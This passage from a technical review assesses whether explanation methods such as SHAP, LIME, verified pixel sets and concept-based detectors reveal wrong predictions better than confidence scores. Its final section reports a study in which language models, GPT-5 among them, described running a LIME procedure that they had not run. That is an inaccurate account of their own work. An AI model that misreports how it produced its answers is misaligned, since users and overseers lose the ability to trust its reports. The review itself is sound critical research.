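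Kathirgamanathan and colleagues say that agreement doesn't mean the model is correct. Three experts who tried the software agreed that it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but the study didn't measure whether they caught any errors. The loan model was wrong on about 73 of its 300 test cases, so it would have suited such a test.

Neely and colleagues object to using agreement between explanation methods even as evidence of faithfulness. They argue that without a known correct explanation, rank correlation shows only that two rankings are similar. Several different rankings could be faithful, so a low correlation doesn't prove that either ranking is wrong. The highest correlations they found were mostly between methods built on one another.

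A high correlation doesn't prove that either ranking is right, because two methods can share an error. If black is stored as zero, gradient × input and integrated gradients with a black baseline both assign zero importance to black pixels. On a photograph of a black bear, the two methods could agree almost perfectly while both assigned almost no importance to the darkest fur, even if the model relied on it.

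### Training models to agree

Developers can also produce agreement on purpose. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, train a network to be accurate and to make two explanation methods agree. In effect, training minimises

$$L = (1-\lambda)L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\bigl(\mu s + (1-\mu)p\bigr)$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ penalises wrong predictions, $p$ is the correlation between the two methods' importances and $s$ is the correlation between their ranks. (The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, presumably by mistake, since that would reward disagreement.) The setting $\lambda$ determines how much agreement counts. The method needs no human annotation.

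They trained for agreement between the gradient and integrated gradients. On housing data with $\lambda = 0.5$, the two methods' pairwise rank agreement on new cases rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between LIME and SmoothGrad, which the training did not use, rose from 56% to 79%. On electricity data, the extra agreement lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

Training networks so that explanation methods agree didn't make the explanations meaningless. When Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features to the electricity data, LIME ranked one among its top five features 11.8% of the time for ordinary networks and 9.1% for networks trained for agreement. The training also made the networks closer to linear, but making networks more linear by another method hardly improved agreement.

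The networks with more consistent explanations were slightly less accurate, which is a warning for anyone deciding which model to trust. Schwarzschild and colleagues leave open whether people would make better judgements with those networks.

### Agreement as a detector of wrong predictions

None of these six papers tests whether a prediction is more likely to be right when its explanations agree. A simple test would be to add an agreement score to confidence, as Chapagai and colleagues did with enrichment. Thackshanaramana's datasets already contain the necessary labels.

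There is some reason to expect that agreement between explanations predicts whether a model is right with an AUROC above 0.5. Thackshanaramana suggests that explanations disagree most for cases near a decision boundary, where errors are also common. But the model's confidence is also low there, so agreement could predict errors without adding anything to what confidence already predicts. Agreement would probably also miss errors like the husky labelled a wolf because of the snow behind it, since several models trained on the same photographs could all rely on the snow.

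## Other signals of error drawn from explanations

Several teams have directly tested how well explanations detect errors. Their results include the best evidence for premise 4, that an explanation can reveal errors that the model's confidence does not. But these detectors often have another advantage over confidence, such as labelled examples of right and wrong predictions or information about the classes from a second model, and the improvement may come from that rather than from the explanation.

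### Distance from earlier correct predictions

X-MAP, the check for spam filters that Zhang and colleagues published in February 2026, has four stages.

1. Train a classifier on 10,017 features of a message. These are 7,000 features for words, 3,000 for phrases and 17 for structure, such as the number of digits.
2. Compute the SHAP value of every feature, separate the evidence for spam from the evidence against it, and keep the 200 most important features.
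3. Group these features into ten topics by non-negative factorization, the technique ICE uses for images. Average the topic contributions over correctly identified spam to get one profile, and over correctly identified legitimate messages to get another.
4. Compare each new message's mix of topics with the profile for its predicted class. The further apart they are, the more suspect the prediction.

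The distance in stage 4 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For a message with topic shares $p_m$ and a profile with shares $q_m$, it is

$$\text{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_m p_m \log_2\frac{2p_m}{p_m+q_m} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_m q_m \log_2\frac{2q_m}{p_m+q_m}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no topic in common. For example, if the spam profile is half prizes and half phone numbers, a message whose evidence for spam is half phone numbers and half greetings has a divergence of 0.5.

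When logistic regression was used to classify a collection of text messages, the average divergence was 0.21 for real spam and 0.55 for legitimate messages wrongly labelled as spam. Zhang and colleagues then measured how well eight versions of the profile detected failures in three classifiers. Their baseline was three established detectors that use only the classifier's output probability. With two classes, all three detectors rank the messages identically, so they are equivalent to one confidence score.

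| Classifier | Predicted class | AUROC, best version of X-MAP | AUROC, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Spam | 0.976 | Lower |
| | Legitimate | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| Support vector machine | Spam | 0.957 | 0.973 |
| | Legitimate | 0.803 | 0.903 |
| Naive Bayes | Spam | 0.948 | 0.982 |
| | Legitimate | 0.728 | 0.864 |

Confidence did better than X-MAP in five of the six cases, even though the table reports X-MAP's best version for each row, chosen after the fact. To catch 95% of the errors among naive Bayes's spam predictions, a user would have to reject 15% of the correct ones using confidence and at least 45% using X-MAP. The headline AUROC of 0.98 comes from the one case in which X-MAP did better.

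It's also unclear whether the profiles came from separate data. Zhang and colleagues describe an even split into training and test messages, but no third set for building the profiles. If they built the profiles from the test messages, each correct prediction helped define the profile it was judged against. One message changes an average over many messages very little, so this probably didn't inflate the results much. Choosing among eight versions on the test data is a bigger concern.

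X-MAP could still provide information that confidence doesn't. The SHAP values of a logistic regression add up to its score minus its average score, so their total is essentially the confidence. X-MAP scales the topic shares to add up to 1, which discards that total and keeps only each topic's proportion.

Zhang and colleagues test this by using X-MAP as a "repair layer". A confidence detector first rejects enough messages to catch 95% of the errors, and X-MAP then restores the rejected messages that fit their profile. The counts below are for the plain topic profile, with totals calculated from the published percentages.

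| Classifier | Right predictions taken back | Wrong predictions taken back |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 903 of 957 (94%) | 78 of 506 (15%) |
| Support vector machine | 2,631 of 3,055 (86%) | 100 of 188 (53%) |
| Naive Bayes | 3,038 of 3,204 (95%) | 214 of 281 (76%) |

Among messages already rejected on the basis of confidence, X-MAP's pass-or-fail result has an AUROC of about 0.89 for logistic regression, compared with 0.66 and 0.59 for the other two classifiers.

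Zhang and colleagues measure the benefit as the number of rejected predictions correctly taken back minus the number wrongly taken back, which gives 2,531 for the support vector machine. This is a poor measure, because taking back every rejected message would score higher, at 2,867. A better comparison would loosen the confidence threshold until it accepted as many messages as the repaired system, then count the errors in each accepted set. The paper doesn't report that comparison. It also doesn't test profiles built from the words alone, without SHAP, so even the logistic regression result could come from comparing messages with labelled examples rather than from explaining the classifier.

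### The number of pixels needed to guarantee a label

Explanation size requires no examples of earlier predictions. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define an explanation as a set of pixels $A$ that guarantees the label. As long as the pixels in $A$ keep their values, changing every other pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ can't change the network's prediction:

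$$x'_i = x_i \text{ for } i \in A, \quad |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for } i \notin A \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(x') = f(x)$$

The set must also be minimal, so that removing any pixel from it would break the guarantee. A program finds such a set by considering the pixels in order, starting with those that seem to matter least. For each pixel, a verifier, which is software that proves statements about a network, checks whether that pixel and those already allowed to vary can all vary without changing the label. If they can't, the pixel goes into the explanation. Testing pixels in batches speeds this up. Unlike a LIME coefficient, the result comes with a proof that it is faithful in this narrow sense.

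An explanation can be the set of pixels that must stay fixed for a prediction to hold. When that set is large, the prediction is fragile and more likely to be wrong. For one network that reads 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, these explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for wrong ones. For a version trained to resist deliberate alterations, the averages were 128 and 311.

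For a simple model, the size of an explanation is just another measure of confidence. Suppose a linear model has four pixels, and changing them by $\varepsilon$ can reduce the winning class's lead over the runner-up by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. If the lead is 0.6, the last three pixels can all vary, because together they reduce the lead by at most 0.5, and the explanation is a single pixel. If the lead is 0.15, only one of the last two can vary, and the explanation has three pixels. The size depends only on the lead and is a coarser measure of confidence than the lead itself. In a neural network, a pixel's effect varies from picture to picture, so size also reflects how sensitive the network is near the picture being explained.

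To test whether size can detect errors, Wu and colleagues took 500 right and 500 wrong predictions for digits, and the same for traffic signs. They call the AUROC of size competitive with that of maximum softmax probability, but don't claim it is higher. They also trained a classifier on 700 of the predictions, using both confidence and size. It correctly sorted 82% of the remaining digit predictions and 73% of the remaining traffic sign predictions into right and wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. They don't report how well the classifier does with confidence alone, so this doesn't show that size adds anything.

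Explanation size did better at a related task, telling digits from other images. Wu and colleagues gave traffic signs and photographs of objects to the digit network, which can only mislabel them. Explanation size separated the signs from real digits with an AUROC of 0.98 and the photographs with an AUROC of 0.93, both higher than for confidence. This result did not depend on labels or a second model, so it is fairly good evidence that explanation size itself is a useful signal, at least when the images are completely unlike the training data.

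The explanations take a long time to compute. Even with the faster search, each took an average of 42 seconds for a convolutional network on digits and 251 seconds on traffic signs. At 251 seconds each, checking 10,000 predictions would take a workstation about 29 days. The networks were also small, and larger ones are harder to verify.

A small explanation doesn't guarantee high confidence either. In *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) studied a similar kind of explanation for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many decision trees and give a positive label if the total is above zero. Suppose one feature contributes 3 and the others together contribute anything from −2.9 to 2. That feature alone guarantees a positive label, so the explanation contains only one feature. But the total may be 5, for a probability of 0.99, or 0.1, for a probability of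 0.52. Chagas and colleagues found that ordinary explanations often cover inputs with much lower confidence than the input being explained. They propose requiring explanations to guarantee a minimum confidence as well as the same label, which makes them only modestly longer.

### Altering the features that matter most

It takes less work to look for fragile predictions by altering the input at random and counting how often the label stays the same. Attribution-based confidence, which Jha and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses an explanation to decide what to alter. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe the method in a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems.

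1. Choose a baseline, such as an input of all zeros.
2. Compute the importance $A_j$ of each feature with a method whose importances add up to the class score, such as integrated gradients.
3. Give each feature a probability of being altered, in proportion to its importance divided by its value:

$$P_j = \frac{|A_j / x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k / x_k|}$$

4. Make many copies of the input, replacing each feature with its baseline value with probability $P_j$.
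5. Report the share of copies that keep the original label.

For example, three features with values 1, 2 and 4 and importances 3, 2 and 4 have importance-to-value ratios of 3, 1 and 1, so their probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The label stays the same in 40% of the copies if it depends entirely on the first feature, and in 80% if it depends entirely on the second.

The method uses the explanation to save computation. A picture has far too many pixels to sample all the combinations, so the method concentrates on the pixels with the greatest effect. But the probabilities of altering each feature add up to 1, so a copy has just one altered feature on average. Taken literally, this would be a very mild test for a picture with thousands of pixels.

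Bloomfield and colleagues say that the method needs no labelled examples and no second model, and that a developer doesn't have to recalibrate it after retraining the network. They also say that its result is a cautious estimate of stability, provided the importances are accurate, which someone would have to justify. They doubt that it would catch an unfamiliar input that lies in a stable region, and would add a separate guard for unfamiliar conditions. A photo of a husky in front of a lot of snow could be such an input, because removing a little of the snow wouldn't change the label "wolf".

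They report no failure-detection AUROC and no comparison with maximum softmax probability. Testing what the explanation contributes would also need a control that alters features without using importances, such as Chapagai and colleagues' mirror-image signal, which takes a single extra prediction.

### A second classifier that reads explanations

Ye and Durrett (2021) ran the best-controlled experiment of this kind in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*. They trained classifiers with and without explanations, on the same labelled examples, to predict whether a text model's answer is right. They call such a classifier a calibrator, although it detects failures rather than adjusting probabilities.

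The text model answers questions by picking out words from a passage. Ye and Durrett trained it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and used it on three other datasets. SQuAD-Adv adds a misleading sentence to each passage, HotpotQA has questions that can require several steps of reasoning, and TriviaQA uses text from the web.

For each answer, LIME or SHAP computes the importance of every word in the question and passage. A program then tags each word by its part of speech and adds up the importance of each kind of word:

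$$F(v) = \sum_{i \text{ of kind } v} \phi_i$$

Ye and Durrett expected a model that ignores the proper nouns in a question to be wrong more often, so one of their features adds up the importance of those words. In the question "Where did Marie Curie study?", if "Marie" has an importance of 0.2 and "Curie" 0.3, the feature is 0.5. They trained a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, on 500 labelled answers to learn which patterns go with errors, rather than setting a rule by hand.

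The table shows the average quality of the accepted answers over all levels of coverage. Quality is an F1 score from 0 to 100, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

| What the detector uses | Labelled answers | SQuAD-Adv | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | None | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Top five probabilities and text lengths | 500 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
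| The same, plus the kinds of words present | 500 | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 |
| The same, plus SHAP importances | 500 | 82.9 | 78.2 | 77.8 |
| The same, plus LIME importances instead | 500 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |

This design separates the value of the labels from the value of the explanations. On SQuAD-Adv, the full detector with LIME beats the highest probability by 13 points. About half of that gain comes from LIME, and the rest from the 500 labels and the simple features. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, LIME adds only 1.1 and 1.6 points, but these gains are several times larger than their standard deviations over 20 random splits. The detector without explanations already includes the model's probabilities, so LIME's gains are the clearest support for premise 4 in any of these studies.

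The large gain comes from an unusual case in which the model's confidence barely helped to identify its better answers. On SQuAD-Adv, the quarter of answers with the highest probability scored 72.4, hardly better than the 70.4 for the top three-quarters. Choosing the best quarter with LIME's help raised the score to 92.3, about the same as the model's score on ordinary SQuAD questions. The misleading sentences share many words with the question, so the model can be confident about the wrong sentence. It then seems to rely on the wrong kinds of words, a regular pattern that a second classifier can learn. However, the 500 answers used to train that classifier involved the same kind of misleading sentence, and users won't always have examples of the kind they face. Ye and Durrett found that a classifier trained this way on one set of questions sometimes works on another.

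If an explanation only repeats the information in the model's probabilities, adding it to them can't improve error detection. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) propose a way to measure this overlap. For a text with two possible labels, they subtract each word's importance for the other label from its importance for the predicted one, add up the differences, and fit a regression that predicts the model's confidence from the total. They count it as a merit if the regression's error is small, since a reader could then tell from the explanation how confident the model is. For detecting errors, a small regression error would be a drawback, because the model's confidence is already available without an explanation.

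Ye and Durrett's method worked, but for flags on chest radiographs, adding a map score to confidence didn't help, even after refitting on local labels. The calibrator may have done better because it learned from the importances of many kinds of words, while the map score was a single number chosen in advance. The tasks differ in so many other ways, though, that the comparison is only suggestive. Ye and Durrett's approach also requires someone to label the 500 answers and think of properties that might matter, such as parts of speech, which have no ready-made equivalent in pictures.

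### Concepts from vision-language models

ORCA, a 2025 method, ranks concepts such as "humps on back" by how well CLIP matches them to a picture. Its extra information is a list of concepts from the language model GPT-3.5, rather than labelled failures or a second image model. Its gains on satellite images were sizeable, but on ordinary photographs it looks weaker in the full results than in those for a single version of CLIP.

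Nguyen and colleagues also included a baseline that describes each class in several phrasings, without concepts, and averages the results. The table gives failure-detection AUROCs for both versions of CLIP.

| Version of CLIP and dataset | Class names | Several phrasings | ORCA-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 0.860 | 0.864 | 0.859 |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 0.807 | 0.792 | 0.805 |
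| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.806 |
| ViT-B/32, CIFAR-10 | 0.889 | 0.893 | 0.890 |
| ViT-B/32, CIFAR-100 | 0.812 | 0.814 | 0.834 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 0.794 | 0.797 | 0.809 |

ORCA-R is clearly better on ImageNet and in one of the two tests on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10, rewording the class names does slightly better than adding concepts. Concepts may therefore help most when there are many similar classes that can be told apart by a list of visual details. The practical gain is small even on ImageNet. At a threshold that accepts 95% of right predictions, the best version of ORCA still accepts 69% of the wrong ones, compared with 73% for ordinary confidence.

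ORCA makes its own predictions from these concepts, so its gain comes from GPT-3.5's knowledge of what the classes look like and is little evidence of whether post-hoc explanations reveal errors. Nanda and colleagues' machine-checkable concepts, which had no such outside knowledge, only matched confidence as a signal of error.

*FailSAE* (2026) finds concepts inside a vision-language model by training a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations. It then trains a classifier to predict failure from the few directions active for each picture. The training takes failures into account to make the directions more informative about errors while keeping them readable. The paper reports better failure prediction than all the baselines it tested. It also finds that when the model fails, the active concepts shift from class-specific ones towards ambiguous or stylistic ones, which resembles the mixture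 of classes that ORCA looks for.

Part of *FailSAE*'s advantage may come from training on known failures, which maximum softmax probability doesn't use. To show that the concepts also contribute, a researcher would have to train a classifier on the same failures with the raw activations and find that it does worse. Ye and Durrett's results suggest that this comparison matters, because on SQuAD-Adv the labels and simple features were as useful as the explanations.

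### Whether explanations are less faithful when the model is wrong

All these methods look for signs of a wrong prediction in the content of its explanation. Explanations of wrong predictions may also be less faithful, in which case a program could test each explanation's faithfulness and flag the prediction as suspect if the explanation fails. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) compared the faithfulness of explanations for right and wrong predictions on ten datasets.

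Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same thing, for example whether "Nikon D850" and "Nikon D750" are the same camera. Three language models (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1) made these decisions and explained each answer with an importance score for each feature of the records and an edit that should reverse the answer. Teofili and colleagues compared these self-explanations with post-hoc explanations, including CERTA, which copies values from other records until the answer changes. They also tested hybrids, which use the self-explanations to decide which features the post-hoc method should alter.

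They measured faithfulness by removing between 10% and 90% of the features, highest scores first, and tracking how well the model still performed, so a lower value is better. They measured validity as the share of suggested edits that reversed the answer, so a higher value is better. The table shows the value for right predictions minus the value for wrong ones.

| Explanations | Difference in faithfulness | Difference in validity |
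|---|---|---|
| Claude, plain instruction | −0.471 | −0.117 |
| Claude, told to reason in steps | −0.480 | +0.132 |
| Claude, given ten worked examples | −0.090 | +0.107 |
| GPT-5 and Llama, all three prompts | −0.05 to 0 | Close to 0 |
| CERTA and the hybrids | About 0 | About 0 |

The post-hoc explanations were about equally faithful whether the prediction was right or wrong. Teofili and colleagues rightly count this as a strength, since someone investigating an error needs an accurate account of it. But it also means that the faithfulness of a post-hoc explanation doesn't help detect wrong predictions.

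Claude's self-explanations were much more faithful when its answers were right, at least under two of the prompts. Teofili and colleagues suggest that hard cases may cause both errors and incoherent explanations. If so, an ordinary confidence score might identify those cases too, but the study doesn't include one.

The size of the difference is also hard to interpret. Performance is measured with an F1 score, which normally compares answers with the true labels. In a group of only wrong answers, that score is zero before the program removes anything. The paper doesn't explain how the measure was adapted to such a group.

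Whatever its cause, the difference would be hard to use to detect errors. It nearly disappeared when the prompt included worked examples, and it didn't appear in the other two models. The study also measures faithfulness over a whole set of predictions, not for each one. Validity is easier to test on a single prediction, because a program only has to make the suggested edit and run the model again. But a failed edit pointed to an error under one prompt and to a right answer under another.

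Asking the models how they had arrived at their scores didn't help much either. GPT-5's answers usually described a LIME run, including the formula for the proximity weights, but in several cases they also stated that the numbers were placeholders or came from a simple rule. Claude's answers described a rule of thumb inspired by LIME and stated that the algorithm hadn't been run, while Llama's varied from record to record. Teofili and colleagues conclude that none of the three models had run a formal explanation method.
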